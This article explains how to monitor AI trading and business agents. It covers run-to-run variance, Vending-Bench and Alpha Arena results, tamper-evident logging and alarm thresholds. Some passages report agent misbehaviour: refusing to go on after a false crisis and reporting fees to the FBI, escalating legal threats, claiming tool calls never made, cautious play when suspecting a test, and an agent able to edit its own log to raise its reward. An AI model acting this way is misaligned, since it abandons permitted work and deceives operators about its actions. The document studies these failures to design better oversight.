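The model's share is (0.5 + 0.5 + 125)/3 = 42, and the variance of the three averages is 16.7. The model therefore accounts for 42 of the total variance of 58.7, or 72 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the failed news search. The operator should look at how the agent handles missing news before changing anything else. A real estimate needs more than four replays per input, because chance differences between replays also move the averages and inflate their variance.

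The replay has to use the same model version, settings and complete input as the original decision. Replaying single decisions can't show how differences build up. For example, an order slightly too large on Monday changes the balance the agent sees on Tuesday. The operator can measure this build-up by repeatedly running whole sessions in a simulated market with a fixed seed. If the orders spread much further apart across whole sessions than across replays of single decisions, the agent is amplifying small differences.

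### Dispersion, drawdown and tail risk in one dataset

Suppose an operator runs five copies of an agent through the same simulated week. Each starts with $100,000, and the table gives account values in thousands of dollars.

| Run | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Interquartile range of daily changes | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 0 | 0% |
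| B | 100 | 108 | 101 | 112 | 103 | 110 | 15 | 8% |
| C | 100 | 103 | 105 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 1 | 0% |
| D | 100 | 104 | 107 | 110 | 88 | 90 | 1 | 20% |
| E | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 1 | 0% |

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Chan and colleagues first remove the trend by taking the change from each point to the next, so that steady improvement doesn't count as instability:

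d(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1), IQR = Q₇₅(d) − Q₂₅(d)

Here V(t) is the account value on day t. The changes in run B, from lowest to highest, are −9, −7, 7, 8 and 11. With five values, the 25th and 75th percentiles are the second lowest and second highest, so the IQR is 8 − (−7) = 15. Runs A and B both end at 110, but only B swings on the way. In a longer record, the operator would compute the IQR in a moving window.

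Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak. If M(t) is the highest value up to day t, then

MDD = max over t of (M(t) − V(t))/M(t)

Run D falls from 110 to 88, a drawdown of 20 per cent. Its IQR is only 1, because the IQR excludes the most extreme changes. Drawdown depends on how often the operator values the account. If the operator valued it only at the start and end of the week, run D's drawdown would be 10 per cent. Chan and colleagues therefore compare long-term drops only between records measured at the same frequency.

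Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes. For a chosen fraction α,

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

where VaR_α(X) is the value that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. The five final values are 90, 108, 110, 110 and 112, with an average of 106. For α = 0.4, CVaR is the average of the worst two, 99. If run D had ended at 60 instead of 90, CVaR would fall to 84, while the IQR of the final values would stay at 2.

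Some tasks require an agent to succeed every time. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed, often written pass^k, is

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Counting a final value above 100 as success, four of the five runs succeed. For k = 3, the estimate is 4/10, or 40 per cent, although the success rate for a single run is 80 per cent. High daily reliability also shrinks over a month. An agent that keeps to its risk rules on 99 per cent of days, independently from day to day, has an 82 per cent chance of keeping to them on all of 20 trading days.

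Chan and colleagues combined drawdown and CVaR, both borrowed from finance, with the detrended IQR in a set of metrics for reinforcement learning, and added a test of whether a difference could be due to chance. To compare the spread of two agents, the analyst pools their runs, divides the pool into two groups of the original sizes in every possible way, and counts how often the difference in IQR is at least as large as the observed difference. With five runs per agent, there are 252 divisions, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.4 per cent. With three runs each, there are only 20, and the smallest value is 5 per cent. When Chan and colleagues tested algorithms on simulated control tasks and Atari games, the one with the best median performance was not always the most reliable.

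Researchers still use these metrics. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies the dispersion measures and CVaR to agents trained with different reward functions. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines them with measures specific to epidemic control. The combined ranking of algorithms was very similar to the ranking by the epidemic measures alone, and both put the same algorithm first. This agreement is reassuring, but it also suggests that the general metrics added little to the choice of algorithm in that case.

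### How runs diverge in Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench*, built by Andon Labs, gave each model $500 and charged it $2 a day to operate a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but in at least one of them it sold nothing. A monitor that looked for large losses would have missed this, because even the worst run ended with $476, only $24 below the starting balance.

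Gemini 1.5 Flash is an even clearer example of how an average can mislead. It built up a high net worth in one run but failed within days in the other four, without selling anything. Its average of $572 represents neither outcome. Because the four failures were similar, the IQR would be close to zero and would not reflect the one success, so the operator also needs to see the individual runs.

Most failures began when the agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. It relied on the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, and the tool returned an error when its sub-agent tried to stock the machine that morning. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent treated the error as a crisis. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime, and refused to go on. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent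 a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini described its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

A full memory doesn't explain these failures well, because across the models the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day the agent's memory filled up. An operator would have noticed the trouble sooner by tracking days without a sale, failed calls and messages without a tool call. The environment also contributed to the spread, since customer demand was partly random and another model wrote the suppliers' replies. Five ordinary runs therefore can't show how much of the spread came from the agent.

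Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests newer models over a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, delayed deliveries, supplier bankruptcies and refund demands. In September 2026 its leaderboard gave these averages over five runs:

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± $373 |

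The table doesn't label the ± figures, and their meaning affects what a reader can conclude. If they are standard deviations between runs, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 is about 4.1 standard errors, too large for luck to be a likely explanation. If they are standard errors of the averages, the gap is about 1.8. Either way, Opus 5 varied nearly four times as much as GPT-5.6 Terra relative to its average balance, and its $245 lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be chance.

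Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports six runs for each of three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Opus 5.5 averaged $1,947 less than Opus 5, but if both vary by $2,094 between runs, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. For Opus 5.5, 24 runs would cost about $11,400, based on the $476 in model charges that Andon Labs gives for one run.

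A low result can also have a consistent cause. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, says Andon Labs observed that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested throughout the simulated year. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. It ranked twelfth. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the effect of this suspicion but would not remove it.

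Andon Labs designs the simulation, runs the models and publishes the scores. Futurism reports that the company also worked on an earlier vending project with Anthropic, one of the developers it ranks. This makes independent repetition more valuable, though it doesn't show bias. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its results from the public leaderboard, so it isn't an independent repetition.

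Final balances also give an operator little idea of what to fix. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, criticises outcome-only tests for this and ties its measures to individual sites and the work done there. It cites other business simulations that trace gains and losses to particular actions. Tracing results to actions is closer to what a monitor needs, because a bad run may stem from a single mistaken restocking attempt months before the final score.

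### Live trading in Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, tested language models with real money. In its first season, which ran for 17 days from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency perpetual futures. These contracts let a trader bet on rising or falling prices with borrowed exposure. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

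| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

These results changed a lot within the season. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* records a point when DeepSeek led with a gain of 46 per cent and GPT-5 had lost 75 per cent. Between then and the end of the season, DeepSeek's account fell by 28 per cent and GPT-5's rose by 65 per cent. Anyone choosing an agent on that day would have seen a much larger difference between the two than there was at the end.

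A fall like DeepSeek's can happen without any fault in the agent. For a simple random walk with no expected gain, the average maximum drawdown over T years is about 1.25σ√T, where σ is the annual volatility. An annual volatility of 100 per cent is plausible for leveraged cryptocurrency, and it gives an average maximum drawdown of about 27 per cent of the starting balance over 17 days.

The next contest, season 1.5, ended in December 2025. Nof1's founder announced that Grok 4.20 gained an average of 12 per cent over two weeks and made money in all four competitions, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a student project, reports that the contest had moved to US shares and describes four trading modes, including one that stressed preserving capital.

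Four profits out of four are better evidence than one, but weaker than they may seem. If each competition were an independent coin toss, a given model would have a 1/16 chance of making a profit in all four, and there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of eight such models did so. The competitions also ran in the same market over the same two weeks, so one lucky view of the market could have produced all four profits.

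Nof1 wrote the prompts, chose the dates and announced the results. Its founder says anyone can verify the trades and the models' outputs, which would make the balances easier to check than a score from a private simulation. But verification can't correct for a short contest or a prompt that suits one model better than another. DataFunTalk's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?* reports that the models were sensitive to prompts and managed risk very differently. Each model had only one account in the first season, so the results don't show how much two copies of the same model would have diverged.

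### Why returns are a slow signal

The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk. If m is the average daily return above the risk-free rate, s is the standard deviation of daily returns and N is the number of trading days in a year, the annualised ratio is

SR = √N × m/s

Over n days, the standard error of the average daily return is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of daily returns. The standard error of the annualised Sharpe ratio is therefore about √(N/n), where N is the number of trading days in a year. This equals 1/√T, where T = n/N is the length of the record in years. For a 17-day cryptocurrency contest, T = 17/365 and the standard error is about 4.6. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most fund managers, could easily record a ratio anywhere from −8 to +10.

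A ratio of 1 is two standard errors above zero only if the record covers four years, which is longer than most operators will run the same model with the same prompt. Using hourly instead of daily returns doesn't reduce the time needed, because n and N both increase by a factor of 24. The approximation also assumes independent returns without extreme jumps, so a real trading record may need to be longer.

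A Sharpe ratio measured over a few days is mostly noise, which is a problem for agents that receive it as feedback. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, its account of the first season, Nof1 says it showed each model its Sharpe ratio with every request for a decision, to discourage excessive risk. A model that took more risk after a high ratio and less after a low one would be changing its behaviour mostly in response to luck.

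Orders accumulate much faster than evidence about returns. An agent that places an order every fifteen minutes around the clock produces 96 a day. Suppose its orders have averaged 5 per cent of the account, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the average rises to 7 per cent. If the orders were independent, the standard error after one day would be 4/√96 = 0.41 percentage points, and the rise of 2 points would be almost five times that.

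Consecutive orders usually resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent orders. If the correlation between neighbouring orders is 0.8 and fades steadily with distance, 96 orders provide only as much information as 96 × (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8), or about 11, independent ones. The rise is then 1.6 standard errors after one day and 3.7 after five, so detecting it still takes days instead of years. The same reasoning applies to leverage and turnover.

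A change in order size may be a sensible response to a new market. The operator can check by giving this week's inputs to last month's version of the agent. If the old version also orders about 7 per cent, the new market explains the rise, but if it still orders 5 per cent, the agent has changed. The operator can also use leverage to judge the danger before a loss occurs. At five times leverage, a 4 per cent move against a position costs 20 per cent of the money behind it, and at ten times leverage, 40 per cent.

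### Variance that averages hide

Frequent measurements can still miss a problem that occurs in only a few situations. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes such a problem in agents that use tools during training. The average reward, entropy and KL divergence from a reference policy stayed stable, while the agent's choices became increasingly extreme in the steps after a tool call.

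The measurement uses the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy. Microsoft took the absolute value of this ratio's logarithm and tracked the 95th percentile separately for text-only steps and steps after a tool call. The percentile rose steadily after tool calls but stayed level or fell in text-only steps.

Tool use can cause high variance because tool results take the agent into situations that were rare under the reference policy, where many of its choices have a low reference probability. The variance of the training updates grows with the square of the probability ratio. Raising a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a ratio of 1.02, whose square is 1.04. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.011 also adds 0.01, but the ratio is 11 and its square is 121. As tool use becomes more common, such cases make up a larger part of training.

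The evidence is limited. Microsoft says it saw the pattern in large-scale training, but its published experiments are short, small and designed to show the pattern rather than estimate its size. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports the explanation. The finding applies most directly to agents that keep learning after release, such as Cursor's coding model. If an agent's weights are fixed, its policy can't drift in this way, but the total spread can still rise if the agent meets difficult tool results more often.

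For both kinds of agent, a large rise in variance in one uncommon situation can barely change the overall figure. Suppose 4 per cent of a trading agent's decisions follow a news search. The standard deviation of its order size starts at 2 per cent of the account in all situations, then rises to 6 per cent after news searches, while the average order stays the same. The overall variance becomes 0.96 × 2² + 0.04 × 6² = 5.28, so the overall standard deviation rises only from 2 to 2.3 per cent. An operator could easily dismiss that rise as noise.

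The operator therefore has to split metrics by situation. For a trading agent, this can mean separating decisions before and after a tool call, successful and failed calls, calm and volatile markets, and periods after gains and after losses. Barton and colleagues found the rise in forced liquidations among their trading agents by splitting their metrics by volatility. Within each group, the operator should track a high percentile as well as the average, since a few very large orders can cause most of the damage.

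Dividing the records by situation leaves fewer observations of each one. If 4 per cent of 96 daily decisions follow a news search, the operator gets about four such decisions a day and 115 a month. The operator can get more by combining records from several copies of the same agent, provided they use the same version and settings. If a situation is still too rare, the operator can save the few inputs that occur and replay each one many times.

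## What to log and who should write the log

An operator can examine the orders that follow a failed news search only if the trace records the search and its failure. Every other measurement also depends on particular fields, which the operator usually can't reconstruct later. The table lists these fields, with example values for one order by a trading agent.

| Field | Example | Some measurements that need it |
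|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 09:45:00.184, record 4 | Time to re-entry; duplicate orders |
| Session, agent and account | Session 81, agent T2, account 5 | Variation between runs |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and reward | Model 3.1, prompt 12, tools 7, reward 2 | Baselines; replays |
| What the agent saw | Cash balance of $9,500, prices, full input text | Replays; splitting metrics by situation |
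| Action requested | Buy $8,000 with a stop 5% below, so $400 at risk | Size response; action entropy; repeated calls |
| Result | Reduced to $5,000 and filled | Loops; tool failures |
| Reward | Realised loss of $250 | Reward–outcome gap |
| Independent outcome | Broker's account value of $9,250 at 10:00 | Reward–outcome gap; loss chasing |
| Cost | 8,400 tokens, $0.03 | Cost per successful task |
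| Limits in force | At most $250 at risk per order | Continuation after a stop condition |
| Human approval | None requested | Separating approved exceptions from breaches |

The log should include the reward function's version number because operators change the function. Cursor rewrote its coding model's reward function to stop the model from withholding edits, and reward values from before and after that change are not comparable.

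The log should record what the agent saw, even if that information was wrong. If a price feed freezes at $100 while the market falls to $90, an agent that bids $100 may look reckless in a log that records only the true price. Recording the frozen price as well shows that the fault was in the feed.

### A sample of records

In the sample below, the trading system reduces any order that puts more than $250 at risk, and each position closes before the next decision. Record 4 is the order from the table above.

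| Record | Time | Account value | Risk requested | Risk executed | Change by next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | $10,000 | $100 | $100 | −$100 |
| 2 | 09:15 | $9,900 | $200 | $200 | −$200 |
| 3 | 09:30 | $9,700 | $200 | $200 | −$200 |
| 4 | 09:45 | $9,500 | $400 | $250 | −$250 |
| 5 | 10:00 | $9,250 | $600 | $250 | +$250 |
| 6 | 10:15 | $9,500 | $250 | $250 | −$250 |
| 7 | 10:30 | $9,250 | $500 | $250 | Not yet known |

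Records 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 follow a fall in account value, so the analyst uses them to measure how often the agent raises its risk after a loss. The agent requested more risk than before in four of the five (all except record 3), or 80 per cent. The executed amounts rose only in records 2 and 4, so a log of executed trades alone would give 40 per cent, half the share found from the requests.

### Why the agent should not write its own log

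An agent's account of its actions can be wrong without any intent to deceive. In its worst *Vending-Bench* run, o3-mini described tool calls it never made, and a log built from its messages would have included them. If an agent's reward is computed from a log it can edit, it could also raise the reward by changing the entries.

The system that executes the actions should therefore write the log. For a trading agent, this can be a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the broker and holds the account password. The gateway logs each request, checks it against the limits, sends the order and logs the broker's reply. If the gateway crashes after sending an order, the log contains a request without a reply, so staff know to ask the broker what happened. If the log is unavailable, the gateway should refuse orders that add risk but still let staff close positions.

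This arrangement works only if the agent has no other route to the broker. The operator can check this by comparing the log with the broker's statement every day, since an order that appears only on the statement must have bypassed the gateway. The agent's explanation of each order is also worth keeping, in a field marked as the agent's own claim.

Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that a gateway can't observe planning, searches or tool use inside the application, so those need their own logging. The article appears on the site of TrueFoundry, which sells such a gateway, so this admission runs against the company's commercial interest.

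### Making later changes visible

Staff may also have reasons to alter a log, for instance after a large loss. Append-only storage lets the gateway add records but not change or delete them. An administrator may still be able to alter records, but chained hashes make the alteration detectable.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a second text with the same code. In a chain, the code for each record also depends on the code before it:

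hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the record, hᵢ is its code and H is the hash function. A toy version multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the risk requested and keeps the remainder after division by 997. Starting from zero, the seven requests in the sample give codes of 100, 309, 806, 461, 933, 260 and 584. If someone changes the fourth request from $400 to $250, the last four codes become 311, 271, 675 and 488. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, because with the toy version anyone could find another set of requests that ends in 584.

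Someone who controls the whole log can change a record and recompute every later code. The gateway should therefore send the latest code and record number, perhaps once an hour, to a system that person can't reach, such as one run by an outside auditor. Changing any record covered by that code will then produce a mismatch. Deleting the last few records leaves a valid chain, but comparing it with the saved record number reveals that records are missing. Records written since the last copy remain unprotected, and the chain can't show that a record was true or complete when the gateway wrote it.

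### Recording the probability of each action

If the log contains the probability with which the agent chose each action, an analyst can estimate how a different policy would have done without running it. The method gives more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often:

V = (1/n) Σ [π′(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π(aᵢ | xᵢ)] Yᵢ

Here xᵢ is what the agent saw at decision i, aᵢ is the action it took, and Yᵢ is the outcome. The old policy is π and the new one is π′.

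Suppose an agent chose a small order with probability 0.8 and a large one with probability 0.2. Over 100 decisions, its 80 small orders gained an average of $5 and its 20 large ones lost an average of $10, for an average gain of $2 per decision. A stricter policy would choose small orders with probability 0.95. To estimate the average gain under that policy, the analyst weights each small order by 0.95/0.8 ≈ 1.19 and each large one by 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which gives $4.25. If the agent's probabilities vary with market conditions, the analyst needs the probability for each decision, because the overall shares of small and large orders would give the wrong weights.

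The estimate is reliable only for actions that the old policy took reasonably often. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.01 and the new policy would always take it, one lucky result counts a hundred times. The weight for a whole session is the product of the probability ratios for all its decisions, so twenty ratios of 1.5 give a weight of about 3,300. If the old policy never took an action, the log provides no information about that action's results.

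The probability can be difficult to get from a language model, because some providers don't return it and many different texts can lead to the same order. The operator can instead replay the saved input many times and count how often each kind of order results. If 20 of 100 replays produce a large order, the estimated probability is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.04. Alternatively, the model can propose several orders, and the operator's own program can choose among them at random with known probabilities.

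### What OpenTelemetry covers and leaves out

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for traces. It divides a trace into spans, each a timed record of one operation, and its conventions set the field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent and for calling one.

The conventions for generative AI are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang reports that the move happened in June 2026 and that, on 21 August, the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release.

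The table compares the fields an operator needs with OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of attributes.

| Field needed | OpenTelemetry attribute | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Session and agent | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `gen_ai.agent.id` | Present only if the application supplies them |
| Versions | `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.response.model` | No version field for the prompt or reward |
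| What the agent saw | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in, and software may shorten it |
| Action requested | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Arguments may contain sensitive data |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Only for successful calls |
| Cost | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens, not money |
| Reward and independent outcome | None specific to either | An evaluation score could carry them |
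| Limits, approvals and action probability | None | The operator must add its own fields |

An operator could store both the reward and the independent outcome as evaluation scores, each with a name, a value, a label and an explanation. The names must make clear which score the agent is optimising, or an analyst may later check the reward against itself. Wang advises adding custom fields to the standard ones, not replacing them, so that general-purpose tools can still read the trace.

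The default settings also leave out content needed for monitoring. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, traces include the full content of prompts, tool calls and tool results only if the operator opts in. With content capture off, a trading agent's trace could show that it placed an order but not the size of the order.

Different services may also use different versions of the conventions. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep its old field names unless the operator chooses the new ones. One service may therefore report `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` while another reports the same quantity as `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, and a total based on either name alone would be too low. Support for the conventions also varies by provider. The database company Greptime (2026) describes the OpenAI library as the most mature, with community libraries covering Anthropic and AWS Bedrock.

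### Full logs and samples

Keeping every trace is expensive, but a small random sample usually misses rare failures. If 10 of 100,000 daily sessions fail and the operator keeps a random 1 per cent, it has about a 10 per cent chance of keeping at least one of the failures.

It helps to keep every session with a warning sign, such as a refused order or a large loss, and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 500 sessions have a warning sign, and 30 of these are failures. A 1 per cent sample of the other 99,500 sessions contains 2 more. Each of those 2 represents about 100 failures, so the estimated total is 30 + 200 = 230. The log must record each session's chance of selection to allow this calculation. The estimate is rough, since 2 failures in the sample are consistent with anything from about 24 to 720 among the sessions without a warning sign.

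The system can apply this rule only after a session ends, so it has to hold each trace until then before deciding whether to keep it. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for sampling decisions when a span begins. They cover the operation, provider, model and server address, none of which indicates whether the session will go wrong.

It should also keep or discard whole sessions. Loss chasing is a relationship between consecutive orders, and if it keeps each record independently with a 10 per cent chance, only 1 per cent of consecutive pairs survive.

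Text takes up most of the storage. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions a day with 20 actions each, and each action is logged as 500 bytes of numbers and 50 kilobytes of text. The numbers take up 1 gigabyte a day and the text takes up 100 gigabytes. An operator can therefore keep the numbers for every action and sample only the text. Five years of numbers would take up about 1.8 terabytes, which is less than three weeks of text would take up.

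### Personal data

The text also contains most of the personal data. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive user information and allows software to filter or shorten them. Replaying a shortened message may no longer reproduce the agent's decision, so the operator may prefer to keep the full text for a shorter time and let fewer people read it. Wang recommends that, before switching on content capture, operators decide what to capture, how long to keep it and who may read it.

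Deleting personal data from a chained record would break the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing the text and a random value outside the record, and putting only a hash of the two combined in the record. It can then delete the text and the random value without affecting the chain. Without the random value, someone could guess a short text, such as a name, and check the guess against the hash.

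### Late outcomes and several services

Outcomes can arrive days after the action. Suppose customers eventually dispute 2 per cent of an agent's payments, and half of the disputes arrive within three days. If the monitor treats a missing dispute as a success, payments from three days ago appear to have a failure rate of 1 per cent, and newer payments appear to have an even lower one. The monitor should compare payments at the same age, for example by counting only disputes that arrived within three days.

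With append-only storage, a late outcome goes into a new record that refers to the original action. This record needs both the time the outcome occurred and the time the information arrived. Otherwise, a test of an alarm on old data might use outcomes that nobody knew about when the alarm would have run.

The records for one order may be spread across the model provider, the agent's program, the gateway and the broker. Staff can join these records only if each service passes on the same identifier. OpenTelemetry's conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, provide for this. The gateway can also attach its own number to each order so that staff can match the order to the broker's statement.

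Matching by time is less reliable. If the gateway's clock runs 40 milliseconds fast and the broker fills an order within 10 milliseconds, the fill appears to come before the order. Sequence numbers show which event came first within one service, but comparing events across services requires accurate clocks.

### EU rules on logs, orders and clocks

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider (the firm that develops the system or has it developed) must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (DATUREX, *Art. 19 AI Act*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the firm that uses the system (European Commission, *Article 26*).

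Both retention duties cover only logs the firm controls. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to the Act's wording.

Article 26(6) of the Act, as reproduced on the site of Cyberday, a compliance software company, requires financial firms to keep these logs as part of the records they already keep under EU financial services law, so they do not need a separate archive. A bank that uses an agent to assess creditworthiness, a high-risk use under the Act, could store the agent's log with the loan file. The Act does not list trading as a high-risk use, so the record-keeping rules for a trading agent come mainly from financial law.

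Article 25(1) of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation requires investment firms to keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years, so a sample is not enough. Under Article 17(2) of the related directive, firms that use high-frequency trading techniques must also keep accurate, chronological records of all the orders they place, including cancellations. If a firm keeps orders for five years but the agent's inputs for only six months, it will still have the orders in the third year but won't be able to show a supervisor what information the agent had when it placed them.

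The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 12.6.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) requires trading venues and their members, participants or users to synchronise the clocks they use for reportable events with Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Its final number is 2025/1155, and its clock articles have applied since 2 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*. The tolerances are in the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025).

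| Activity | Maximum difference from UTC | Timestamp precision |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or better |
| Voice trading, negotiated trades, and quote requests that need a human reply or don't allow algorithmic trading | 1 second | 1 second or better |
| Trading venue that takes over 1 millisecond to process and acknowledge an order | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or better |
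| Trading venue that takes 1 millisecond or less | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or better |

Precise timestamps don't guarantee the right order of events. Two clocks that are each within 100 microseconds of UTC can differ by up to 200 microseconds, so timestamps alone can't establish which of two events less than 200 microseconds apart came first.

An agent that decides every fifteen minutes would normally count as algorithmic trading but not high-frequency trading, and the annex, as adopted in June 2025, has no row for that category. A firm running such an agent should confirm the tolerance with its regulator. Until then, one millisecond, the figure for slower venues, would be a cautious choice.

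Article 16 also requires venues and their members, participants or users to document how their clocks trace back to UTC and to review compliance at least once a year. They must be able to identify the exact point where the system applies a timestamp and show that this point stays the same. An agent's log should store separate times for the model's reply, the gateway's record and the order's departure, because these may be seconds apart.

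These legal records may still be too narrow for monitoring. High-frequency firms must record the orders they have placed, but an order that the firm's own limit blocks never reaches the market. An operator that wants to measure attempts has to log them itself.

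## Setting statistical alarms

Once the log records what a trading agent attempts, an operator can calculate how often the agent raises its risk after a loss and decide when a rise in that rate should trigger an alarm. This involves choosing a unit of observation, building a baseline, deciding what size of change matters, setting a threshold, and reviewing the alerts. Reducing the false-alarm rate (the share of normal cases that a detector flags) tends to increase the detection delay (the time or number of observations between the start of a problem and the alarm).

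### The unit, the baseline and the harmful rate

The unit of observation can be a step, a session or a day. For loss chasing, a natural unit is one decision after a fall in account value, scored 1 if the agent requests more risk than before and 0 otherwise. If an agent makes 96 decisions a day and half follow a loss, the monitor gets 48 observations a day. Single decisions give the earliest warning, but consecutive decisions tend to be similar. Sessions are closer to independent and suit a reviewer who has to read a whole trace. Daily totals smooth out differences between busy and quiet hours, but a problem can run for a day before the monitor has its first observation of it.

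AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises operators to collect two to four weeks of baseline data for each agent. For this agent, two weeks would provide 672 observations. If it raises its risk in 8 per cent of them, the standard error of that rate is about 1 percentage point. Someone should read a sample of the baseline sessions before relying on them, in case the agent was already chasing losses.

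The harmful rate should depend on how much damage the behaviour can do. The examples below assume that a rate of 8 per cent is normal and that a rate of 20 per cent would do more damage than the operator can accept.

### Fixed thresholds and moving averages

A fixed threshold might trigger an alarm on any day with at least 8 raises among the 48 observations. If the decisions are independent, an agent with a normal rate of 8 per cent reaches the threshold on 3.5 per cent of days, or about once a month. A harmful agent with a rate of 20 per cent reaches it on 77 per cent of days. Increasing the threshold to 11 cuts false alarms to about one in 835 days, but the harmful agent reaches it on only 36 per cent of days, and the average wait for an alarm grows to 2.8 days.

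A daily count also ignores the days before. Seven raises a day for five days never cross the threshold of 8, although 35 raises is nearly twice the 19 that a normal agent would make. A moving average carries earlier observations forward. One common form gives each new observation x a weight λ:

z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t − 1)

With λ = 0.02, a normal agent's average has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points, so a threshold three standard deviations above the baseline is 16.2 per cent. If the true rate jumps to the harmful rate of 20 per cent, the average should cross the threshold after about 57 decisions. With λ = 0.05, the average responds faster but is noisier, and the three-standard-deviation threshold rises to 21 per cent, which is above the harmful rate.

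Averaging windows can also delay the first possible alarm. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models' answers decline over long conversations, the monitor averaged 20 turns at a time and ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. The first planned change came at turn 34.

### Why hourly significance tests raise false alarms

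A significance test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once. If the analyst runs it every hour on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the chance grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. It still reaches about 25 per cent after 20 equally spaced tests, and approaches 100 per cent if testing continues indefinitely.

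*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) measured a version of this problem in language-model agents. After each step of a run, a second model scored the run's chance of success. On a set of question-answering tasks, the researchers stopped any run whose score fell below 0.40, aiming to flag at most 40 per cent of successful runs. The rule flagged 60 per cent of successful runs. Poorly calibrated scores may explain part of the excess, but even accurate scores would not have guaranteed the target, because the rule stops a run if its score falls below 0.40 at any step.

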